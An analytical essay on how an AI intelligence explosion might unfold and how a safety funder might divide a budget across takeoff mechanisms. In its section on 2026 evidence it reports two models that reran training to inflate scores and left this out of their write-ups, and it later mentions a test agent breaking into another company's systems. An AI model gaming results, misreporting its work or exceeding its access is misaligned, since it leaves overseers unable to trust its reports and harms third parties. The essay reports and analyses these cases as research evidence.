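Davidson thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, partly because he finds a ceiling below ten implausible. He expects compute to slow the loop only in its late stages, after several factors of ten. The table suggests that compute could start to slow it somewhat earlier. With 1,000 times the labour, research is 32 times as fast if σ is 1, but only ten times as fast if σ is 0.83.

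### Some innovations work only at larger scale

An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the main innovations of the period on small models to find out where this gain came from. Together, the innovations explained less than a tenfold gain.

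Most of the rest came from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In the experiments, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in training runs of 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continues up to 10^23 operations, the total gain is more than 20,000-fold.

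This is a problem for the loop because training runs cannot grow much while the stock of chips stays fixed. Some of the past growth in efficiency could not then be repeated, and an r based on that growth would be too high. However, Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments above 10^18 operations, so their main result extrapolates over five orders of magnitude.

Better data may explain much of the progress instead. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined publicly known training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. At 10^19 operations, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than doubled each year. This is far below Epoch AI's guess of tenfold a year, although companies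 may have gained more because they have private methods and train much larger models.

A feedback loop might work fairly well if progress comes from better data. AI systems could filter text, write training problems and build simulated training environments, perhaps without larger training runs. Epoch AI mentions this possibility but adds that data improvements could also depend on scale.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that dependence on scale makes an explosion less likely, but thinks the effect is small. He argues that companies probably compare each new model with methods from a few months or a year earlier, and training runs do not grow very much in that time. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and last year's algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match it, an apparent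 gain of about 3.3 times. At last year's scale of 10^25, the old algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match the new ones, so the gain on fixed hardware would be 2.5 times.

How much this correction matters depends on how close r is to 1. In Davidson's example, it lowers the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter, so a company measuring r in the usual way would need a value above 1.3 to be over the threshold. The actual size of the correction is unknown because companies have not published the necessary comparisons.

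The two sides' forecasts differ less than their arguments do. In 2025, Davidson gave a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute for training would grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. Epoch AI's newsletter post, which predicts strong compute bottlenecks, gives about a 15% chance of software progress of that size in a year.

### Direct evidence from 2026

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI can invent a training method on its own. They gave two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of chip time each and no internet access. Each model had to devise, implement and test a method that beat a strong existing one. For comparison, Owen and Bye used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that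 introduced SDPO.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. It also slowed training, and with equal training time the legitimate part of the method achieved only 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until they got better scores by chance, although both wrote in their reasoning that this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up barely mentioned the repeats, and Sol's left them out.

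Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had apparently learned about SDPO in training but still did not match its results. So carrying out ideas seems to be a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them. But the evidence covers only one technique, and many human researchers with the same chips would probably also fail to match a published success. Owen and Bye also think models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

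Prime Intellect, an AI company, saw something similar when it ran recent models as autonomous researchers. None found a fundamentally new method, but they differed a lot in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, which are both part of research taste.

Anthropic's internal figures look much more favourable to the loop. In September, the company estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027. Anthropic based its estimate on ratings by its own models, which is a weakness given how Fable 5 described its results to Epoch AI. But much AI research consists of building and improving things with a clear target, and AI may be able to lead that work well before it can invent a method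 like SDPO.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has almost doubled in speed also needs some caution. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the speed-up falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

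*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Jared Kaplan, 2026) contains the best recent evidence against the scale objection. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

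Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports an example from Kaplan's data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Their scores on Anthropic's capability index still rose, from 130 to 133 to 140, because of reinforcement learning, in which a company trains a model by rewarding good results.

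A software feedback loop would need large gains like these without much larger training runs. It would also need enough chips for experiments, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company can keep its final training runs small while using a lot of compute on the experiments that lead up to them. Kaplan's evidence therefore makes the scale objection less convincing but does little to settle the value of σ.

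### Better chips, more chips and a more automated economy

If chips do limit the software loop, AI can still speed up its own development by improving the supply of chips. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) classifies explosions by the feedback loops that drive them. A software intelligence explosion uses only the software loop. In an AI-technology explosion, AI also designs better chips. In a full-stack explosion, AI and robots also help build the factories, equipment and power supplies needed to produce more chips.

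Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country, and a full-stack explosion to spread it across many countries and industries. The table extends this reasoning to the other mechanisms, based on who controls the scarce input.

| Mechanism | What sets the pace | Who gains power | How much warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software feedback loop | Research labour and compute for experiments | The leading AI company, or its government | Perhaps months, with most signs inside the company |
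| Better chip design | Time to design, manufacture and install new chips | Chip designers and manufacturers, along with AI companies | Probably a year or more, with new products as a sign |
| More chip production | Construction of factories, equipment and power plants | Countries with industry, energy and key suppliers | Several years at first, with visible construction |
| Broad automation | Investment and the speed at which firms can expand | Owners of AI, machinery and scarce resources | Probably years, with signs in economic statistics |
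| Gradual diffusion | Adoption by people and institutions | Many users and firms, within limits set by regulators | Years to decades |

A company can use a better algorithm in its next training run, but it has to wait longer for a better chip, because engineers must finish the design and a manufacturer must produce it in large numbers. AI might shorten the design work considerably, but the chips would still take time to manufacture. Expanding production takes even longer, because manufacturers have to build the factories first.

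Because of these delays, the hardware loops would start slowly, but they could become very fast later, particularly if robots could build more robots and factories. People negotiating a treaty on chips therefore could not assume the early pace would last.

Hardware progress could also let AI companies dominate. A company that can afford most of the new chips may gain more than the firms that make them. How widely power is spread in a full-stack explosion therefore depends on whether suppliers can bargain for a share of the benefits or refuse to sell.

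Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates automation across the whole economy. In the simulation, society invests in chips, factories, data centres and research on hardware and software. This raises effective compute, which lets AI automate more kinds of work and run more "digital workers" for each kind. The economy then produces more and can invest more in AI. *GATE* includes the software loop, but its main cycle runs through economic output.

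Several things slow this cycle. Adding chips and other equipment quickly costs extra, and AI development can run into energy limits. If AI automates only some tasks, the rest hold back output, much as scarce compute holds back research. Investors also have less reason to pay for chips if they doubt that AI will automate a task.

*GATE* is better suited to exploring this mechanism than to predicting its speed. It assumes a benevolent planner who chooses investment to maximise the value of future consumption, so it can't be used to predict which companies or countries would gain power. It also reduces algorithmic progress to a single quantity and leaves out differences between small and large training runs. Still, it shows how investment could accelerate AI progress even if AI were a mediocre AI researcher, as long as AI was profitable enough in other jobs to pay for the next generation of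 chips.

### Gradual diffusion

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people and institutions will set the pace at which AI changes society. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. Each stage has its own delays. Electric motors, for example, took decades to deliver their full benefits because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Hospitals and other organisations where mistakes can be fatal have another reason to wait, since a model that performs well on a test may not be reliable enough in practice.

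Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. An AI system needs access to money, equipment or authority to have large effects, and people can decide how much of these to give it. Under this mechanism, power stays with the many organisations that adopt AI and the governments that regulate them. There should be plenty of warning, because early failures happen while most of the economy has not yet changed. This is part of why they favour resilience as a policy.

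This account's main weakness is that an AI company can adopt its own models very quickly. If Anthropic's estimate is roughly right, Claude went from leading almost none of the company's research to leading a quarter of it in six months. Hospitals and courts could not slow this change. Slow adoption outside AI companies would reduce the revenue that pays for chips, but it might not stop a software loop that had already started.

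Narayanan and Kapoor's view therefore depends on how much AI can improve without real-world experience. If getting better at medicine, engineering or politics requires trials and experience in those fields, even a very capable AI researcher would have to wait for results. If AI can learn most of what it needs from existing data and simulations, slow institutions offer much less protection.

### Several mechanisms at once

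These mechanisms can operate at the same time. A company could use AI to improve its algorithms while chipmakers use it to design better chips and most hospitals are still working out how to use models from two years earlier. People inside the company would see a takeoff, but a hospital manager might reasonably describe the same year as gradual diffusion.

One mechanism can also take over from another. In the production function, for example, doubling compute doubles the ceiling on research speed. With σ at 0.83, AI labour alone could make research up to 32 times as fast. After that, research could speed up further only as the supply of chips grew, so physical scale-up would take over from the software loop at a point that depends on σ.

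The researcher Ege Erdil's estimates allow for both a fast and a slow route. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, but his median date for full automation was 2040. An allocator who planned only around the median would ignore the 20% chance of an explosion within little more than two years.

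The running example assumes that only one mechanism occurs, so the allocator can treat 0.5 as the probability that the software loop sets the pace while safety work could still change the outcome. If the loop ran for a year and then reached a limit on chips, laboratory work would have been useful during that year. Compute and treaty work could become more valuable afterwards, if people still had enough control to use it.

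## Where an extra unit of safety work does the most good

The value of extra work on a mechanism is the mechanism's probability multiplied by its leverage. The most likely mechanism may not be the best one to fund, because extra work may achieve little under it. In the running example, the first unit of laboratory work is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, the first unit of compute and treaty work 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and the first unit of adoption safeguards 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

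With these numbers, a first unit of work does the most good when it addresses the most likely mechanism. If the allocator instead gave gradual diffusion a probability of 0.5 and the software feedback loop 0.2, a first unit would be worth 0.5 on adoption safeguards and 0.6 on laboratory work. Laboratory work would then come first even though the loop is the least likely of the three mechanisms.

So the leverage weights can matter as much as the probabilities. Most arguments about the weights compare early dates with late ones, or fast takeoffs with slow ones, and only some apply to mechanisms.

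### The case for assuming a fast takeoff

In 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord argued in an essay for the Global Priorities Project that safety research should generally focus on fast takeoffs, meaning those that last months, weeks or days. Their argument has four steps:

1. In a slow takeoff, concern about AI spreads through society while there is still time to act. Public support could match or exceed support for work on climate change, and people might do hundreds of times as much safety work as they had done before.
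2. Researchers in a slow takeoff can see what kind of AI they are dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable than work done in advance.
3. A fast takeoff leaves little time for any of this, so most of the useful work has to come beforehand.
4. Extra work does more good where there is less of it.

Suppose the value of an extra unit of safety work is inversely proportional to the total amount of work, and a slow takeoff attracts 100 times as much work as a fast one. If an early unit is worth 1 in a fast takeoff, it is worth 0.01 in a slow one. Someone who gives a fast takeoff a 10% chance should then expect 0.1 from the fast case and 0.009 from the slow case, so people who think a fast takeoff is unlikely can still have reason to prioritize it.

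The fourth step assumes that early work adds to later work without affecting it. A commenter on the essay suggested that people who start early might instead shape how society approaches a slow takeoff. If later work is 100 times as large as all the work before it, making the later work 1% more productive is worth as much as doing all the early work again. This is a good reason to fund a new field or institution early, but a weaker reason to fund one more technical paper.

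Part of the first step has happened before any takeoff. Philanthropic giving to AI safety roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026, and governments now pay for some of the work. A slow takeoff would probably still attract much more, but the ratio may be well below the hundreds that seemed possible in 2014.

A newer problem affects the third step. AI companies now plan to use AI systems for safety research during takeoff, and these systems could do a great deal of work in a few months. If a company replaced each researcher with 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and 6% of this labour went to safety, six months would yield 27 years of safety research for every researcher the company used to employ. The 6% is the share of research compute that Anthropic gave to safety in one week of July.

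Nobody can count on that labour, though. In the summary of his interview with Ajeya Cotra, Robert Wiblin points out that no company had committed to a particular fraction, and that competitive pressure might be irresistible during the loop. People would also have to check work by systems they do not yet trust. If the plan works, extra safety research by humans will generally do less good, but developing methods for checking AI's research and pressing companies to commit to a fraction will help just as much.

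### Why strategy should not assume one

Cotton-Barratt and Ord limit their advice to direct technical work. They argue that a strategy that assumes a fast takeoff is a mistake, because strategic choices can change how likely a fast takeoff is. They think people should generally push for a slow takeoff.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave the example of AI modelled closely on the brain. Such a system might be hard to understand and control, which would be bad in a fast takeoff. But for the same reason it might be worse at improving itself, so building it could make a fast takeoff less likely. Anyone who considered only fast takeoffs would miss this benefit. They also warned that publicity about the power of self-improvement could encourage people to build self-improving systems.

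The running example has the same problem because it treats the probability of each mechanism as fixed. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 50% under the software feedback loop and 70% under physical scale-up. A rule on research compute that moves 5 percentage points of probability from the loop to physical scale-up raises the overall chance of a good outcome by 0.05 × 20, or 1 percentage point, even if it makes neither mechanism safer. An allocator who assumed the loop would happen would value this effect at zero.

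### How much the future is worth if safety work succeeds

Preventing a catastrophe is worth more if the future it saves is better. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill developed this point in January 2026, in the Forethought note that compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They distinguish two ways to do good:

- *Takeover impact* is the reduction in the risk that AI takes over, multiplied by the value of the future if it doesn't.
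- *Trajectory impact* is the increase in the value of a future without AI takeover, multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover. Preventing a coup carried out with AI is an example.

If p is the chance of avoiding takeover and v is the value of the future if we avoid it, the expected value is p × v. A small change in p adds Δp × v, and a small change in v adds p × Δv. Arguments about neglected work are only about Δp.

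Taylor and MacAskill each estimated v by multiplying four probabilities. The first is the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power, in which fewer than 20 people control nearly everything. The second is the chance of avoiding other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics and major wars. The third is the chance that enough people with good enough values hold power, and the fourth is the chance that they reflect well and strike good bargains with people who hold other values. A v of 1 would mean that a nearly ideal future is certain.

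| AI research fully automated by the end of | v, Taylor | v, MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

So on Taylor's estimate, the future is worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 scenario, and on MacAskill's it is worth 54% more. Both expect a slower takeoff and a better-prepared society in 2035. They rate 2045 lower than 2035 mainly because they expect authoritarian governments, China's in particular, to have more influence by then.

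Taylor and MacAskill put little trust in these numbers. They initially expected the future to be worth more on longer timelines. They write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily rank the 2027 scenario first. Their main point, they say, is that v needs to be considered at all.

The breakdown supports their caution. If only the first two probabilities differed between 2027 and 2035, the future would be worth just 4% more on Taylor's figures and 6% more on MacAskill's. Nearly all the difference comes from the terms for values and reflection. Taylor calls the numbers for both "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure about reflection.

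### Why researchers and funders get different advice

On these estimates, someone who wants to prevent AI takeover should focus on a 2027 takeoff only if they can reduce the risk by at least 29% to 54% more in that case than in a 2035 takeoff. Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet this threshold, because an early takeoff would leave little time to train others and experienced people would be scarce.

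For money, by contrast, Taylor and MacAskill recommend focusing on scenarios closer to 2035, because they doubt that a short period could usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars. A later takeoff gives funders time to expand gradually. It is also more likely to be slow, and could include a long period in which funders can pay for human-level AI researchers that remain under human control. These would be much easier to add in large numbers than human researchers. People who work on trajectory impact should focus on even later scenarios, since the chance of avoiding takeover is probably higher then.

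The advice to funders applies best to very large sums. Returns diminish faster when there is little time to spend the money, but the first grant for an early takeoff may still do at least as much good as the first grant for a later one. In the running example, the leverage weight of 3 would stay the same, but the value of laboratory work would level off sooner.

The difference in the value of the future, 29% to 54%, is small next to the differences that neglect could produce. If an extra unit of work reduced risk ten times as much in a neglected early takeoff, work on that case would do far more good on either estimate. The difference in value is also small next to the disagreements about probability, which Taylor and MacAskill deliberately set aside.

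Ord has since warned against applying the case for early scenarios too widely. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord still wants governments to prepare more for AI that arrives soon, but suspects that people in AI safety may have gone from hedging against that possibility to betting on it. Ord gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a book or institution that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its value. In the podcast interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord adds that even a 50% loss matters little if the project would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact.

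The discount would be larger for someone who expects transformative AI sooner than Ord does. But even a project that loses 65% of its value comes out slightly ahead if it would otherwise do three times as much good as the alternative. Most slow projects do not have benefits that large.

### Scenarios in which success is still possible

Neglected work does a lot of good only if it can still change the outcome. Some people in AI safety therefore favour working on scenarios in which success remains possible. They argue that if catastrophe is nearly certain in a fast takeoff, an extra unit of work does more good when aimed at a slower one. Optimists can reach the opposite conclusion by similar reasoning. If AI will probably go well, most of the remaining danger may lie in unusually early or fast takeoffs, so extra work on those may do more good.

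A simple formula shows when the pessimists are right. Let the chance of success be W^k / (W^k + D^k), where W is the total amount of safety work, D is the amount that gives even odds, and k sets how sharply the chance rises as W passes D. The table uses D = 100.

| Total work W | Chance of success, k = 1 | Gain from one more unit | Chance of success, k = 3 | Gain from one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
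| 10 | 9% | 0.8 points | 0.1% | 0.03 points |
| 100 | 50% | 0.25 points | 50% | 0.75 points |
| 1,000 | 91% | 0.008 points | 99.9% | 0.0003 points |

When k is 1, an extra unit of safety work does the most good where the least work has been done, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord assume. When k is 3, a tiny effort is almost hopeless and a huge one is almost certain to succeed, so extra work does far more good when the existing effort is somewhere in between.

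A commenter on the 2014 essay raised this possibility, and the reply was that the correction should be modest because no argument about the problem's difficulty was very robust. Someone who cannot tell whether D is 10 or 10,000 should not expect a sharp threshold at 100, so a low k fits their uncertainty better.

But a fast takeoff could also make the problem harder. With k at 1 and W at 10, raising D from 100 to 1,000 cuts the gain from an extra unit from 0.8 points to 0.1. That is still more than the gain in a slow takeoff with 1,000 units of work and a D of 100, but less than the gain in one with only 100 units. The pessimists' conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much work other people would do in a slow takeoff.

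### Which arguments apply to mechanisms

When takeoff starts is correlated with its mechanism, but a software feedback loop could start in 2035, and physical scale-up could begin next year. An argument about takeoff dates also applies to mechanisms if it depends on how long takeoff lasts, who can see it or what limits it, but not if it depends only on the years before takeoff starts.

| Argument | What it says about dates | Does it apply to mechanisms? |
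|---|---|---|
| Other people do less work | Favours early dates | Yes. A loop inside a company may last months, while factories take years to build |
| Near-term AI is easier to predict | Favours early dates | Only weakly. Even an early loop could produce systems very unlike today's |
| Money, skills and careers have time to grow | Favours late dates | No. They can also grow before a loop that starts late |
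| Treaties and movements need many steps in sequence | Favours late dates | Partly. Physical scale-up leaves more time after takeoff starts |
| Funders can hire AI workers during takeoff | Favours late dates | Yes. It requires a slow takeoff, whatever the date |
| Politicians may become more willing to regulate AI | Favours late dates | Partly. Elections follow the calendar, but visible construction and job losses can change opinion |
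| China may gain influence | Lowers the value of late futures | Partly. Industrial capacity matters most if chip production sets the pace |

The argument that safety work adds less when others will do it anyway carries over best. Baumann (2017), in *Strategic implications of AI scenarios*, applies it to AI that resembles an economy, with many systems and no single agent in control. Large failures would be costly, so customers and regulators would push the industry to make its systems safe, and a small group of donors could add little. Technical research on controlling a single powerful agent would also be less relevant, and a gradual process with many participants would be hard to steer.

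This supports giving gradual diffusion the lowest weight in the running example, but only for work that other people have a reason to do. Baumann makes exceptions for questions that others would still neglect and for safety techniques that might stop working as AI becomes more capable. Adoption safeguards could fall under the first exception. For example, hospitals have good reason to avoid accidents with AI, but perhaps less reason to share reports about them with competitors.

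Other arguments concern self-improvement itself. In the July interview, Ord describes four dangers that could arise even if AI only speeds up AI research for a while:

- Research on capabilities could speed up more than safety research.
- A misaligned model could pass its aims on to the models it helps design.
- A sudden jump could skip the smaller accidents from which society usually learns.
- The first company to start the loop could gain an overwhelming lead.

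All four dangers apply whether the loop starts in 2027 or 2040, and they support giving the loop a high weight. However, extra safety work does not necessarily help most where the danger is greatest. Laboratory work can reduce the second danger, for instance by detecting a model's hidden aims. It does less about the fourth, because a secure and well-behaved system could still give one company too much power.

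The leverage of work on a given mechanism also depends on when takeoff starts. If a software feedback loop started in 2035, governments and companies might already have spent a decade preparing for it. Laboratory work done today would then be less scarce than if the loop started in 2027, even if both takeoffs lasted only months. The leverage weight of 3 is easiest to defend for an early loop, and an allocator who expects a late one should probably lower it.

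### If governments and companies adjust their own effort

The weights assume that a unit of safety work from a donor adds a full unit to the total, but companies and governments may respond by doing less safety work themselves or by taking more risks.

Companies already have commercial reasons to do some safety work, since harmful products lead to lawsuits, regulation and a bad reputation. A company has reason to pay for this work until its next dollar would earn more spent on making models more capable. If a donor funds the same work, total effort may hardly change, because the company can cut its own spending, an effect economists call *crowding out*.

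Better safety techniques could lead a company to release more capable and dangerous systems, even if its own safety spending stays the same. Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* calls this *risk compensation* and compares it to people driving less carefully as cars become safer.

In Trammell's model, outsiders do S units of safety work, and a company then chooses a level of capabilities C. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S), and the company values survival at C + k, where k is how much better it thinks life without AI is than extinction. The company maximises e^(−C/S) × (C + k) by choosing C = S − k, which makes the chance of survival e^(k/S − 1).

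If k is 0, the chance of survival is always about 37%, because the company raises C just enough to cancel every improvement in safety. If k is positive, which Trammell considers the more typical case, extra safety work makes survival less likely. The table uses k = 1. In the last column, the company gains nothing from raising C above 1.

| Safety work S | Chance of survival, C unlimited | Chance of survival, C at most 1 |
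|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 47% | 78% |
| 10 | 41% | 90% |

When S is 1, AI is so dangerous that the company does not deploy it. A little more safety work makes deployment worthwhile, which raises the risk. After that, each improvement in safety raises the risk further if the company still has much to gain from more capable AI. If the company already builds the most useful AI it can, extra safety work makes that AI safer.

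Trammell thinks compensation is probably only partial in most cases, partly because companies need time to respond. A commenter replied that safety concerns were not holding AI developers back much, so better safety techniques would not make them much less cautious. Trammell broadly agreed about the present but thought this might well change. The objection based on compensation therefore grows stronger once companies start to delay or withhold models on safety grounds.

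Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a more favourable case. Some developers spend up to a limit on safety, choosing whatever reduces risk most for the money, so a cheaper technique gets them more safety within the same limit. The dispute is largely about whether a company fixes its safety budget or its level of risk. Donors can help a lot by making safety cheaper if the budget is fixed, but a company aiming for a fixed level of risk may use the improvement to move faster.

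Preventing small accidents would do less good if those accidents would have prompted governments to pass useful laws sooner. In 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* quotes US representative Ted Lieu citing the incident when he and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Some people therefore conclude that companies should hold back certain safeguards until AI is capable enough to take over.

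That conclusion is risky, because nobody knows exactly when AI will reach that point, and a bill introduced after an accident may never become law. How governments respond also depends on the mechanism of takeoff. Under gradual diffusion, they have years to react to visible failures, so they may offset much of what donors do. In a software feedback loop, the warning accidents may never happen, or people outside the company may not learn of them. Governments then have less to react to, so donors' work is more likely to add to the total.

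Crowding out follows the opposite pattern and is most likely for laboratory work, which AI companies have the most reason to fund themselves, particularly if it makes their products more reliable. They have much less commercial reason to develop treaty verification, although they could respond to a campaign for a treaty by lobbying more. Donors can limit the problem by funding laboratory research that companies would otherwise neglect, or tests that show when a model is more dangerous than its developer believes.

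In the running example, the first unit of laboratory work is worth 1.5 if companies offset none of it, and the first unit of compute and treaty work is worth 0.6. If companies offset a fraction f of laboratory work, its first unit is worth 1.5 × (1 − f), which equals 0.6 when f is 0.6. Assuming nobody offsets compute and treaty work, the first unit does more good there only if companies offset more than 60% of laboratory work.

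## Dividing the budget by expected value

The value of a first unit tells the allocator where to start spending but not when to stop. An allocator who follows *expected value* picks the division with the highest average benefit, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the units that go to laboratory work, compute and treaty work, and adoption safeguards, the allocator maximises

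p₁L₁g(x₁) + p₂L₂g(x₂) + p₃L₃g(x₃), where x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 100.

Here p is the probability of a mechanism, L is its leverage weight and g(x) is the good that x units of work do. The products pL are still 1.5, 0.6 and 0.2.

The best division depends on the shape of g. If returns are constant, so that g(x) = x, the hundredth unit of laboratory work does as much good as the first. The best division then puts all 100 units into laboratory work, because each unit spent on anything else gives up at least 0.9 in expected value.

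If returns diminish, the allocator should keep moving units between the three kinds of work until the last unit of each does the same expected good. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, used this principle of equalising marginal returns in its global health and wellbeing portfolio. A common choice for g is the logarithm, ln x, which means that every doubling of spending adds the same amount of good. The next unit then adds about 1/x, and the last units are equally valuable when

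p₁L₁/x₁ = p₂L₂/x₂ = p₃L₃/x₃.

This holds only if spending is proportional to probability times leverage. The three products add up to 2.3, so laboratory work gets 1.5/2.3 of the budget, or about 65 units. Compute and treaty work gets about 26, and adoption safeguards get about 9.

Because ln x falls without limit as x approaches zero, the allocator must spend something on every mechanism, however unlikely. Replacing it with ln(1 + x) removes this requirement and barely changes the split, which becomes 66, 26 and 8. Adoption safeguards would then get nothing if their product fell below about 0.02.

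### How far the split moves when the inputs change

Suppose the allocator lowers the probability of the software feedback loop from 0.5 to 0.25 and scales the other two up to 0.45 and 0.30. Or suppose the probabilities stay the same but the leverage weights are reversed, with 1 for the loop and 3 for gradual diffusion.

| Assumptions | Products pL | Split with logarithmic returns | Split with constant returns |
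|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.5, 0.6, 0.2 | 65, 26, 9 | All to laboratory work |
| Loop at 0.25 | 0.75, 0.9, 0.3 | 38, 46, 15 | All to compute and treaty work |
| Leverage weights reversed | 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 | 29, 35, 35 | Compute and treaty work ties with adoption safeguards |

Under constant returns, lowering the loop's probability does not change the split until the probability falls below 2/7 (about 0.29), when the whole budget moves to compute and treaty work. Under logarithmic returns, the split changes gradually, but laboratory work still loses more than 25 units.

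A change of this size is well within the range of expert disagreement. In the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model, research taste alone kept takeoff accelerating in 38% of simulations, while Forethought put the chance that software progress initially accelerates at about 60%. The ranking of the leverage weights is also disputed.

At least with logarithmic returns, a wrong split does less harm than the change in the shares might suggest. If the loop's probability is really 0.25 and the allocator still spends 65, 26 and 9, the expected loss equals that of cutting a well-divided budget by 14%. If the leverage weights should have been reversed, the loss equals that of a 31% cut. An allocator therefore has little reason to argue over a few units, but a mistake about leverage can waste a substantial part of the budget.

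### Filling gaps left by other funders

The calculation so far treats the allocator as the only funder. If others have already spent 60 units on laboratory work and 10 on each of the other two, the allocator's 100 units bring the total to 180. The ideal division of 180 is about 117, 47 and 16. Subtracting what others have spent leaves 57, 37 and 6 for the allocator to add.

A funder with only 10 units should put them all into compute and treaty work. The next unit there is worth 0.6/10 = 0.06, compared with 1.5/60 = 0.025 in laboratory work and 0.2/10 = 0.02 in adoption safeguards, and compute and treaty work stays ahead until it has received another 14 units. Giving it all 10 does about a third more good than copying the ideal split of 65, 26 and 9. For the funder with 100 units, filling the gaps does only about 1% more good than copying the split, because a budget that large fills most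 of the gaps anyway.

A small funder should therefore look for gaps, but several small funders may find the same one. If five of them each put 14 units into compute and treaty work, that work would end up with 80 of the 150 units in total, about twice its ideal share. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (2017) suggests that publishing the size of each gap helps donors coordinate. If one charity needs $5 million and another $2 million, donors can give to them in a ratio of five to two. But a published gap can make donors think that further money is useless once the gap is filled, when returns usually fall smoothly.

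The allocator can also count neglect twice. The loop has a high leverage weight partly because others will have little time to help once it starts, and the allocator counts this again by including their expected future spending when looking for gaps. One way to avoid this is to let the weights reflect the work others will do later and subtract only what they have already spent or committed.

### Where the probabilities come from

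There are no past takeoffs to count, so the probabilities have to come from forecasting models, arguments about bottlenecks and expert judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk assessment, compares AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle. The engineers who warned about the launch had no large statistical trials to draw on either. It argues that rough and contested probabilities are normal in risk management, and unavoidable when doing nothing is itself an option. This is a good defence of using uncertain probabilities, but it doesn't justify moving the whole budget whenever one of them crosses 0.29. Some decision rules rely less on probabilities or don't use them at all.

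A forecasting model also gives the probability of an outcome only on the assumption that the model is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, correct for this by splitting the probability into two parts. If X is the outcome and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

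Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail because its background theory is inadequate, its model applies the theory badly, or its calculations contain a mistake. The forecast behind *AI 2027* had at least two of these problems. The bug in its code was a calculation mistake, and letting AI speed up research without making ideas harder to find was a failure of the model. The assumption that an excellent AI researcher will soon excel in every other field is closer to background theory.

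Modest doubts about each part of an argument add up. If the theory has an 80% chance of being adequate, the model a 70% chance given the theory, and the calculations a 90% chance of being correct, the whole argument has about a 50% chance of being sound (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9).

The correction for possible flaws matters most when the estimated probability is extreme. A one in a thousand chance of a flaw would hardly change an estimate of 10%. Forecasts of takeoff rarely give extreme probabilities, but their chance of being structurally wrong is much higher than one in a thousand, so the correction still matters.

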